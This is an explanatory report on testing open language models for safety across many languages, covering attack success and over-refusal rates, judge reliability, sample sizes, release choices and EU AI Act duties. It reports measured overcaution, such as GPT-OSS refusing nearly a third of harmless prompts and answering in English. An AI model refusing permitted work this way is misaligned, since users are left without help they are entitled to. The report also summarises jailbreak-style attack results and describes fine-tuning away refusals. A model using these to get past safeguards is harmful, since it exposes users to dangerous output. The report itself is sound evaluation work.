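A model can have a low attack success rate because its answers are unreadable. The Hausa model wrote such poor Hausa that none of its answers counted as unsafe. A model can also have a low rate because it refuses in the wrong language. On RefusEU, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to fewer than 2 percent of prompts in every language, but it answered only about 15 percent of Polish prompts in Polish and 1 percent of German prompts in German. It almost always sent the same one-sentence refusal in English.

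Language-identification software can find such answers if it recognises the language. A simple script can find answers that are empty, repeat themselves endlessly or copy the prompt. In a second MSafeTemp test, with prompts derived from WildGuardMix, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. The researchers excluded such answers before calculating the rates, which left 85 percent of that model's answers across all languages. Excluding them is sensible if the report also gives the share of usable answers. Otherwise a model that rarely gives a usable answer in Amharic may look as well tested as one that always does.

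Native speakers have to judge the quality of the remaining answers, for example by counting errors by type. Kocoń and colleagues had experts mark ten Polish school-leaving essays from each of four models for errors of vocabulary, word formation, syntax, inflection and style. The experts found 44 errors in the essays by Llama 3.1 70B, 17 in those by a PLLuM model and 9 in those by GPT-4. A small team could mark 30 ordinary answers and 30 refusals this way after each stage of training, to check whether the model writes well except when it refuses.

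### Why English results mislead

Kocoń and colleagues first tested two chat models in English and Polish on DoNotAnswer, a widely used set of questions that a model should refuse. They then had another model, Mistral Small, write new harmful prompts in each language. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | DoNotAnswer, English | DoNotAnswer, Polish | New prompts, English | New prompts, Polish |
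|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 3.51 | 0.32 | 24.27 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 1.81 | 2.87 | 28.73 | 23.15 |

A team that tested only in English with the new prompts would have found Llama much safer, but in Polish the two models were about equally unsafe. A team that used only DoNotAnswer, even in Polish, would have thought both were fairly safe. Kocoń and colleagues suspect that developers may have trained their models, directly or indirectly, on well-known tests like this one. The new prompts were also harder, as they were written in styles meant to get past safeguards.

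Llama's 24-point gap doesn't measure the effect of language alone, because Mistral Small wrote the English and Polish prompts independently and one set may be harder. The English prompts still got unsafe answers from Mistral Nemo more than a quarter of the time, so they weren't simply weak. The judging is also in doubt because Llama Guard doesn't officially support Polish. Translating the new English prompts into Polish and having Polish speakers correct the translations would have given a cleaner comparison.

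#### Open models in up to 60 languages

MSafeTemp allows a closer comparison because its translated and English prompts come from the same requests. The table's first three columns of figures show attack success rates on the HarmBench-based test, and the last shows over-refusal rates.

| Model | Original English (%) | Translated (%) | Localized (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
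| GPT-OSS, 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus, 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus, 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

Olmo had a perfect score in English and one of the worst in other languages. Its attack success rate was 2.5 percent in Spanish, 25.1 percent in Bengali and 25.8 percent in Albanian. Llama did worse in English than in the average language, which may be because it refuses less of everything in English, including only 0.7 percent of harmless prompts. In Dutch, it gave unsafe answers to 0.4 percent of harmful prompts but refused 27.8 percent of harmless ones. Llama's average attack success rate was low, but its rate in Yoruba was 16 percent, so it isn't a safe choice for every language.

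Whether a model does worse in English or in translation can depend on the test. Gemma did worse in English on the HarmBench-based test, but on the WildGuardMix one its rate rose from 0.8 percent in English to 3.2 percent after translation. Qwen had low rates of both errors in the table, but it refused 17 percent of harmless prompts on the WildGuardMix test. Larger models weren't always safer, as the larger Apertus had a higher attack success rate on translated prompts than the smaller one. GPT-OSS had almost no unsafe answers, but it refused nearly a third of harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which judged its answers, belongs to the same model family, so Neuwinger and colleagues advise some caution about GPT-OSS's scores.

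#### What changed between Apertus versions

The 8-billion-parameter Apertus seems much safer in version 1.5 than in version 1, as its average attack success rate fell from 10.1 to 1.9 percent. Over-refusal rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent, so part of the gain comes from refusing more requests in general. The results for individual languages are more worrying. Each cell below gives the figure for version 1 followed by version 1.5.

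| Language | Attack success, translated prompts (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.1 / 1.9 | 10.2 / 25.1 |
| German | 7.7 / 0.1 | 13.3 / 36.0 |
| Swahili | 17.8 / 8.4 | 3.6 / 14.1 |
| Hausa | 10.1 / 11.1 | 1.2 / 0.0 |
| Zulu | 7.7 / 9.0 | 1.1 / 0.6 |
| Yoruba | 9.6 / 15.5 | 0.0 / 3.1 |

In Hausa, Zulu and Yoruba, the new version still refuses almost no harmless prompts, and its attack success rate didn't fall. The most likely explanation is that it hardly refuses more prompts in these languages than the old version did. A team working in Yoruba that read only the average would think the model had become five times safer, even though it had become less safe in Yoruba.

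The improvement also shrinks when users try to get around the safeguards. When the researchers placed localized HarmBench requests inside known types of text designed to defeat refusals, version 1 gave unsafe answers to 31.8 percent of the prompts and version 1.5 to 24.6 percent. In a smaller experiment with version 1, such attacks succeeded 26.1 percent of the time on average, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 64.8 percent of the requests. A low rate of unsafe answers to plain requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a persistent user.

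### What localized prompts add

A localized prompt refers to groups, events, laws or products of the target culture. On average, localized prompts didn't cause more failures than translated ones, even though models may know less about local extremist groups or insults. In MSafeTemp's paired comparison of seven leading models, localized prompts had lower attack success rates than translated ones for five models on the HarmBench-based test and six on the WildGuardMix test. With localized prompts, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus rose by about 2 points on the first test and fell by about 2 on the second.

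Localizing a prompt in MSafeTemp can change its wording as well as its terms. To separate the two effects, Neuwinger and colleagues made a version that changed the wording around the local terms only where grammar required it. They compared attack success rates on the same requests in 12 languages.

| Version of the prompt | Apertus, 8B (%) | Olmo 3.1, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic terms | 11.2 | 14.0 |
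| Local terms, free rewording | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Local terms, original wording | 13.1 | 13.3 |

The failure rates with generic and local terms are similar, but the failures were often on different requests. Of the requests that produced a failure with at least one kind of term, 45% did so with both for one model and 40% for the other.

The ablation doesn't fully establish the researchers' conclusion that localized prompts reach failures that translation alone misses. A model often fails on one version of a template and not on another, so two sets of generic terms might also give different results on many requests. Comparing two generic sets would show how much of the difference comes from the local terms, but the ablation didn't include this.

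The case for localized prompts is strongest in Hausa. Seven of the eight models in the table above had higher attack success rates with localized Hausa prompts than with translated ones. Apertus 1.5's rate rose from 11.1 to 38.6 percent, which is too large a difference to ignore even though the two figures may cover different mixes of harm. The mixes may differ because there were only about 170 localized prompts per language on average, and local terms suited some requests better than others.

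MSafeTemp's local terms came from a language model, so they can't cover harms the model didn't learn about in training. The average score for cultural fit was good, but the Greek score was only 3.23 out of 5. None of the raters checked an African language, so a Hausa team can't use their scores to judge whether its prompts are realistic. The team could ask speakers from different regions and occupations to write 50 to 100 prompts about local scams, insults, remedies and disputes. Speakers could also write a generic version of each prompt, so the team can check whether the local reference caused a failure.

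### Translated and locally written benchmarks

Early multilingual safety benchmarks mostly reused English material. Kocoń and colleagues give XSafety, published by Wang and colleagues in 2024, as an example of machine translation followed by post-editing. Translation makes it easier to compare languages, because every language gets the same requests. But as described earlier, it also keeps English assumptions about harm and can soften a prompt.

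Newer benchmarks try to fix some of these problems. IndoSafety covers Indonesian languages and SEA-SafeguardBench Southeast Asian ones. LinguaSafe tests whether models are too sensitive as well as whether they are safe. MSafeTemp uses LinguaSafe's harm categories to label its prompts. It describes regional benchmarks as more valid locally, but notes that many cover only selected regions or test guard models instead of chat models.

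Prompts written by people aren't necessarily harder for a model. Aya's red-teaming set separates harms that are similar everywhere from local ones. RefusEU describes it as the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts in eight languages. Neuwinger and colleagues also used the set to test the four chat models from their training experiments. The table shows the results before that training, next to the MSafeTemp rates given earlier.

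| Chat model | Aya, attack success (%) | MSafeTemp, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8B | 0.7 | 10.3 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.8 | 15.9 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 2.1 | 21.5 |

On Aya, all four models seem safe enough to use, but their MSafeTemp rates are about 5 to 20 times as high. The tests use different judges and languages, so the table can't show whether human writing caused the difference. Developers have also been able to train on the Aya prompts since 2024, so a benchmark that was hard when native speakers wrote it may have become easier.

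Results can vary just as much within one language. On Polish prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 3.5 percent on DoNotAnswer and 24.3 percent on the new prompts by Mistral Small. Krasnodębska and colleagues report 7.7 percent on RTP-LX and 11.5 percent on PolygloToxicityPrompts, two multilingual tests of toxic text. For RefusEU, their main table gives 2.25 percent and an appendix table gives 13.21 percent for what appears to be the same model. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the name of the test, and a small team can fairly compare its own rate with one from another paper only if the prompts and judge are the same.

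A small team will probably do best with both a corrected translation of a public benchmark, for comparison with other models, and a smaller, private set of locally written prompts. If the model does much better on the public set, the private set is the better measure of its safety.

### How far to trust a model judge

Model judges are more reliable for some labels than for others. In PLLuM's tests, the main judge was Llama 3.1 70B, which compared each answer with a reference answer on seven criteria. Its agreement with human raters averaged 84 percent and was lowest, at 63.2 percent, on whether an answer was concise. Agreement was 100 percent on whether a model had wrongly refused a harmless prompt and 98.4 percent on whether a model had wrongly accepted a harmful one.

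These two high figures are encouraging because they concern the two error rates a safety test needs. But refusals are often easy to recognise by their standard phrases, and Kocoń and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human labels. They warn that judges still struggle with subtle safety violations, cultural references and correct language. In a separate test on emails and formal applications, judges gave higher scores when asked about all the criteria at once than when asked about each separately. A team should therefore ask its judge separate questions, such as whether the model refused, whether the answer contains harmful help, and whether it is in the right language.

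#### Two guards and a tie-breaker

Krasnodębska and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard to label answers in the RefusEU tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini decided when the two disagreed. An audit of the dataset's rejected answers suggests why one guard isn't enough. Each of these answers had an unsafe label from at least one guard. A researcher read 100 of them per language in machine translation and judged 96 dangerous in Polish, 93 in English, 63 in Latvian and 57 in German.

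If a team counted every answer that either guard flagged, its German attack success rate could be nearly twice the true one, while its Polish rate would be about right. The tie-breaker should reduce such errors, but the audit didn't measure by how much. The safety instructions printed in the paper also have a slot for the model's answer but none for the question. A judge needs both, because "yes, twice that amount would be enough" could be harmless advice about flour or dangerous advice about pills.

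#### What counts as a successful attack

Judges can also disagree because they define success differently, as in the conflicting tests of MPO described earlier. MSafeTemp counted only unsafe compliance, but its judge was strict about what that included.

To check their judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models label a sample of the same answers. The sample included 2,496 answers to harmful prompts, with extra answers that the first judge had called unsafe. Of the 1,134 answers the first judge had called unsafe, Llama Guard 4 also labeled 542 unsafe, and Llama 3.3 70B labeled 523 unsafe. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the first judge counting answers as unsafe when they complied only in part or gave information with both harmless and harmful uses.

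Most comparisons between models still pointed the same way under all three judges. For example, the researchers' safety training reduced attack success whichever judge scored the answers. The rates themselves are much less certain. A model with a published rate of 10 percent could have a rate of about 5 percent under a more lenient judge, so a team should publish its definition of an unsafe answer with a few borderline examples.

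The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on how a refusal is defined. The judges agreed well on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but much of the over-refusal after supervised fine-tuning consisted of partial or hedged answers. When the researchers counted only full refusals, most of the increase disappeared. A team can make this difference visible by labelling each response as answered, partly answered or refused.

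#### Having people check the judge

Native speakers should label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's labels. Simple percentage agreement can mislead if nearly all the answers have the same label. If 95 percent of answers are safe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with a perfect human rater 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

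A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For attack success, the MSafeTemp judge had a kappa of 0.40 with Llama Guard 4 and 0.46 with Llama 3.3 70B. For over-refusal, its kappa with Llama 3.3 was 0.90.

Kappa can also be misleading. In MSafeTemp's human check, two German speakers assessed whether 40 prompts had the right labels. They agreed on 39, or 97.5 percent, but their kappa was zero. One of them had accepted every label, so the agreement expected by chance was also 97.5 percent. A team should report percent agreement, kappa and the counts.

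The sample has to include answers that the judge labeled safe, or the harm it missed will go unnoticed. Suppose a judge labels 40 of 500 answers unsafe, a rate of 8 percent. Speakers read all 40 and agree that 28 are unsafe. They also read a random 100 of the other 460 and find three unsafe ones, which suggests about 14 among all 460. Adding these to the 28 gives 42 unsafe answers, a corrected rate of 8.4 percent.

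The corrected rate is close to the judge's only because the errors happen to cancel out. It is also imprecise, because three in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 to 8.5 percent among the answers labelled safe, which puts the overall rate between about 6 and 13 percent. The best way to narrow the range is to read more of the answers labelled safe. At a minute each, one speaker can read the 140 answers in this example in under two and a half hours.

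### How many prompts a test needs

A test uses only a sample of the prompts that people might send, so its results would vary with a different sample. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

Two versions of the Hausa model refused 11 percent of 200 harmless prompts. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 200), or about 4.3 percentage points, so the true over-refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 15 percent. The untuned model's rate of 9.6 percent is well within this range, so the test gives no good evidence that those two versions refuse more often than the untuned model.

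The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, a team can ask how high the true rate could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of no failures. For 500 prompts:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

A model that gives no unsafe answers to 500 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6 percent, or six unsafe answers per 1,000 similar requests. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same limit. The limit is about 1.5 percent with 200 prompts and about 6 percent with 50. The MSafeTemp paper gives a confidence interval of 0.0 to 0.0 percent for Olmo, which had no failures on 200 English prompts. The interval was calculated by repeatedly resampling the results, which can never produce a failure when the original results contain none. Olmo's true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent.

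These calculations cover only sampling error. They assume that the judge labelled every answer correctly and that the prompts resemble what users will send. A perfect score on 500 blunt requests does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate for disguised ones.

#### Related prompts count for less

Several versions of one request are not independent, because a model that refuses one is more likely to refuse the others. Olmo's 13.7 percent rate across all languages comes from about 174,000 prompts, but these are all versions of the same 200 requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues resampled whole requests with all their versions, the interval ran from 12.2 to 15.2 percent, or 1.5 points either way. Treating the prompts as independent would have given a margin of only 0.16 points. A test with about 2,000 independent prompts would be as precise as this one. A small team that writes 100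 requests in five versions should also resample by request, or at least calculate its margin as if it had closer to 100 prompts than 500.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than estimating a rate for one. Suppose a team wants to know whether safety training has raised over-refusal from 5 to 10 percent. If it used different prompts for each model, it would need about 430 per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would usually need fewer if it gave both models the same prompts, because it could look at the prompts on which they differ. If the tuned model refuses 18 harmless prompts that the original answered, and answers four that the original refused, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Speakers of the language can then read those 22 pairs of answers to see what kind of question the tuned model has started to refuse.

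## Deciding what to release and what to disclose

A developer who finds a fault in an open model after release can't recall the model, because people who have downloaded the parameters can keep and share their copies. Before release, the developer can choose between a base model with a warning, a chat model, and a chat model with a guard. It can also restrict who may download the model, or delay the release.

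### Prelude 9B and its warning

OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026, and by the next day others had uploaded derived versions to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The consortium also published intermediate versions, training code and most of the training data. Everything is under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change, share or sell the model.

OpenEuroLLM describes Prelude as a foundation for research and further fine-tuning. The model isn't aligned, has no refusal behaviour and isn't ready to serve as a chatbot. The consortium also warns against using it for high-stakes decisions or mistaking its fluency for accuracy. The benchmarks in the announcement cover knowledge, reading and grammar, but not safety. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists safety evaluation in all the EU's official languages among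 the project's goals.

OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude is not "safety-filtered" but doesn't define the term. It could mean that nobody removed toxic text from the training data, or only that the model comes without a filter for its answers. Much of the data came from collections that other groups had already cleaned in their own ways, so a team planning to build on Prelude would have to trace each collection to find out what abusive text the model was trained on.

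OpenEuroLLM promised a post-trained version within a few weeks. On 5 December it still listed that version as work in progress.

### Is a warning enough?

Researchers need base models because continued pretraining and weight merging both start from one. Later training can wear away any refusals that the first developer adds. Other public projects release base models in the same way. The *ALIA-40b Model Card*, which describes a large multilingual model from Spain, has a warning about unsafe output at the top and strongly recommends further training before deployment. *TildeOpen 30b* states that the Latvian company Tilde's model, which the European Commission helped fund, can't yet follow instructions and has no safety alignment.

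The usual objection to a warning is that people will build chatbots on the base model anyway, and with Prelude this takes little work. On Hugging Face, birgermoell describes turning a version of Prelude into a chat model, *oellm-9b-256k-sft*, by training it on instruction data for 14 hours and 36 minutes on 16 GPUs. A preference stage, described in *oellm-9b-256k-simpo*, took another 5 hours and 23 minutes on eight GPUs, bringing the total to about 277 GPU-hours. The preference data consisted of exam questions, and neither version has had a completed safety evaluation. People downloaded the second version 487 times in a month.

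Both models belong to an OpenEuroLLM experiment, so this isn't a case of an outsider ignoring the warning. birgermoell, in *Qwen3.5-9B-EU-SFT*, describes related work as part of the consortium's post-training programme. The model cards (the pages that describe a model to people who download it) also state plainly that the models are not production assistants. Still, the example shows how easily someone with a cluster can turn a base model into a chatbot without any safety training.

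Such a chatbot might behave like PLLuM's instruct versions, which gave unsafe answers to more than 70 percent of harmful Polish prompts. The chatbot's users may not see the warning either, because Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute a model to keep its copyright and attribution notices, but not its safety advice.

Supporters of open release can argue that anyone who wants a chatbot without safeguards can already build one from another open base model, but the strength of this argument depends on the language. In OpenEuroLLM's own German tests, Prelude scored below Qwen3.5 9B on average, so it adds little for someone who wants to write abusive German. A new base model for Hausa or Igala might be the first that writes the language well enough for a convincing scam message. Such a model would also be the most useful to speakers, so the added risk is a reason to do more safety work before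 the release rather than to abandon it.

A warning is therefore enough for an intermediate research version or a model that writes no better than existing ones. In other cases, the developer should also make the warning easy to follow by publishing a few hundred refusals and harmless examples in the target language, with a separate set of test prompts. Later builders would then not each have to start with English data.

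### Chat models, guards, gates and delay

A chat model with its own safety training is the best default for a release that the public will use, because every downloaded copy comes with the refusals and most people will probably run it as it is. The team has to pay for the data and tests, and someone with a GPU can still remove the refusals, as the community models in the RefusEU experiments show.

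Some chat models come with only a warning. According to Wiro, a company that hosts models, the card for EuroLLM-9B-Instruct states that its developers haven't aligned it to human preferences and that it may produce harmful content. Such a warning offers less protection on a chat model than on a base model, because a chat model is ready for conversation and many users will never open the card. UTTER, the EU-funded project behind EuroLLM, has since revised its post-training, according to the project's *Model Card for EuroLLM-9B-Instruct-2512*. The fine-tuning data for a larger model in the same family are public, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*, so other teams can count the refusals in each language.

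Adding a guard makes the most sense when the developer also hosts the model, because a host can correct the guard once for all its users. The Swiss supercomputing centre, for example, is offering Apertus 1.5 to Swiss academics through its own servers, according to EPFL. People who download the model have to install the guard and its updates themselves, so the developer should publish the model and guard together, with instructions that start the guard by default.

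With gated access, people have to apply or accept terms before downloading a model. The developer then knows whom to contact about a serious fault, and can turn down an applicant who plans to sell an untested health chatbot. A gate also keeps out people without a university address, who may include the volunteers and teachers the project wants to reach. Gating works badly with a licence like Apache 2.0, because anyone who gets access may legally upload the model elsewhere. It is more useful for a short trial with a few organisations that agree not to pass the model on.

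If OpenEuroLLM had waited a few weeks, it could have released Prelude with its official chat version, and newcomers would have had a safer model to choose from the start. But people who wanted to build their own chatbots could still have downloaded the base model after the delay. Waiting would also have held up researchers, and planned dates often slip. Delay is worthwhile when the team has found a particular fault, such as the chat model giving dangerous medical advice in one of its languages, and someone is working on it. If the model is otherwise ready, the team could instead release it and leave that language off the supported list until the fault is fixed.

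### What developers disclose

The table compares nine releases. "Not done" means the developer says it did not take the step. "Not reported" means the announcement or model card doesn't mention the step, so the developer may still have taken it. A dash means the table doesn't show whether the developer took the step, though the developer may have disclosed this.

| Release | Toxicity filtering | Refusal training | Safety tests in target languages | Stated limits |
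|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B, base | Not "safety-filtered" (undefined) | Not done | Not reported | Not for chatbots or high-stakes decisions |
| oellm-9b-256k-simpo, chat model built on Prelude | Not reported | Not reported | Not completed | Research only; weak at facts, arithmetic and Swedish grammar |
| Apertus, chat | Classifiers in nine languages | Alignment that included a charter | Done, in a separate paper | May be inaccurate, illogical or biased |
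| Apertus 1.5, chat | Not reported | Not reported | Done, in a separate paper | Not reported |
| PLLuM, chat | – | Done, in Polish | Done, in Polish | – |
| EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, chat | – | No preference alignment | – | May produce false or harmful text |
| ALIA-40b, base | – | Not done | – | May be unsafe, biased or misleading; needs further training |
| TildeOpen 30b, base | – | Not done | – | Can't yet follow instructions |
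| MORENA | – | – | – | Developer recommends fine-tuning |

These nine are not a representative sample, because all but MORENA come from Europe and well-documented public projects are easier to find than poorly documented ones. The South African start-up Vambo AI trained MORENA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) doesn't mention safety, but a short news report wouldn't necessarily cover it. The company's advice to fine-tune MORENA leaves at least some responsibility for safety with whoever adapts it, as with Prelude.

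Developers often publish safety information where few users will see it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the toxicity filter for the first Apertus in their technical report, but the model card for the 70-billion-parameter version doesn't mention the filter or that it covers only nine languages. The card lists more than 1,800 supported languages, so a reader could easily assume that the same safeguards apply to all of them.

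Test results can be just as scattered. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, also co-wrote the MSafeTemp paper, which found Apertus 1.5 less safe than version 1 in Yoruba. EPFL's announcement of Apertus 1.5 has no safety results, possibly because the tests came later. The developers could still add the results to the model card.

The chat models built on Prelude have had less safety work than PLLuM or Apertus, but their model cards are unusually frank. birgermoell reports that the preference stage reduced the score on reasoning and mathematics from 5.9 percent to zero, and points out that a successful loading test is not a safety evaluation. These details are more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model than a general statement that language models make mistakes.

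A small team can fit the essential facts on half a page. For a Hausa model, an entry might read: "The model gave unsafe answers to 42 of 500 harmful prompts and refused 22 of 200 harmless ones. Two speakers checked 140 answers. We did not test the model on Hausa mixed with English." The team should also name the judge, link to the definition of an unsafe answer, and list the languages that its toxicity filter and refusal data covered. If it skipped a step, it should write "not done", because readers can't otherwise tell whether the team skipped the step or forgot to mention it.

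### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products built with them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations for a model that generates language. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. A common estimate of the number of operations is:

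training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. OpenEuroLLM gives Prelude's size as 9.095 billion parameters, so training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. That is more than five times the lower threshold and about one-eighteenth of the upper one.

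By the same estimate, training the larger Apertus took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, also between the two thresholds. The 7-billion-parameter model that the PLLuM team trained from scratch took only about 7.6 × 10²¹. A model the size of MORENA would need about 11 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³, more than Prelude used. Most models that small groups train from scratch will fall well below the lower threshold. The European Commission partly intended this. It raised the threshold after deciding that small research models by academic groups and non-profits were not typical of what the Act should cover.

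Calling a model a research foundation doesn't exempt it from the Act. The Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but in the Commission's view, uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU places it on the market. The same applies to a university in Nigeria or Singapore whose model exceeds the threshold. When a consortium releases a model, the coordinator is usually the legally responsible provider.

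#### Duties for open models

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as of July 2026, providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of open models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. OpenEuroLLM attached such a summary to Prelude's model card.

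A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a non-commercial licence disqualifies the model, which matters for a team whose safety data has a non-commercial licence, as PKU-SafeRLHF does. The developer may verify users before giving them access if the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. It may collect users' personal data only for the model's security. The licence can also forbid particularly dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

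These rules require little safety work from the provider of an open model like Prelude. The provider doesn't have to filter toxic text, train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it in any language or publish its failure rates. Only providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate and reduce risks. Prelude's provider is even exempt from writing the technical documentation that would describe how it tested the model.

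The Act also places few duties on people who adapt a model. Under the guidelines, they normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Prelude, that is about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 3.3 trillion tokens of further training, which is more text than any underserved language has. The first stage of training for the Prelude chat model described above processed at most about 1.6 billion tokens and took roughly 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, some 2,000 times below the limit. Turning a model that only continues text into one that answers requests is the change that matters most for safety, but it takes too little compute to reach the limit.

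Someone who offers a chatbot to the public has other duties. According to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Act exempts open-source AI systems, with exceptions that include high-risk systems and those that interact directly with people. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* by 高 (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A Latvian speaker would learn from this notice that the chatbot is an AI, but not whether its refusals work in Latvian.

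#### Enforcement

The guidelines are not binding, but they describe the approach the Commission intends to take (BioDiritto, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

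### Who fixes the model after the grant ends

People may use an open model for years after the project that made it has ended. OpenEuroLLM depends partly on an EU grant and is already working on a 32-billion-parameter model. Researchers on a project like this may have moved to new jobs or a newer model by the time someone reports that Prelude's successor gives dangerous advice in Maltese.

Apertus has better prospects than most projects because two permanent universities and a national supercomputing centre support it. Its developers plan regular updates over the coming years, according to EPFL. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents, and the Basel news outlet Bajour runs a copy on its own equipment. Copies like Bajour's stay the same until someone installs a new version, so developers need a way to tell users about serious faults, such as a mailing list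 and a dated list of known problems.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also promised a filter that would delete personal data from the model's answers without retraining the model, and they gave an address for removal requests. They advise users to download an updated filter every six months, but the model card still has no filter to download. A small team could distribute updated lists of slurs and scam phrases for its guard in the same way, as long as it budgets for someone to produce the updates.

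EU regulators can't fill this role. The Commission has set up separate complaint channels for the public, companies that build on models, and whistleblowers, but these channels are for suspected breaches of the Act. Since the Act doesn't require a model like Prelude to refuse anything, a report of dangerous advice in Maltese might not concern a breach.

Before release, a project should name a permanent institution to receive reports, with a shared mailbox rather than one doctoral student's address. If handling reports takes two hours a week, that is about 100 hours a year, which a university may be able to cover after a grant ends. At least one person who handles reports has to read the target language. That person can check whether the fault occurs in the current version, add the prompt to the private test set, and use the guard to block the worst cases while others prepare a new version.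 The team should also rerun the harmless prompts before releasing that version, since a hurried fix can easily raise over-refusal.

If nobody can do this work, the team should put an end date for support on the model card. It can also hand the model to another group, along with the refusal data, the test prompts and the record of past reports. If the model has a serious fault, the team can also remove the download and explain why. Existing copies will remain, but their users will be able to find out what is wrong with the model.
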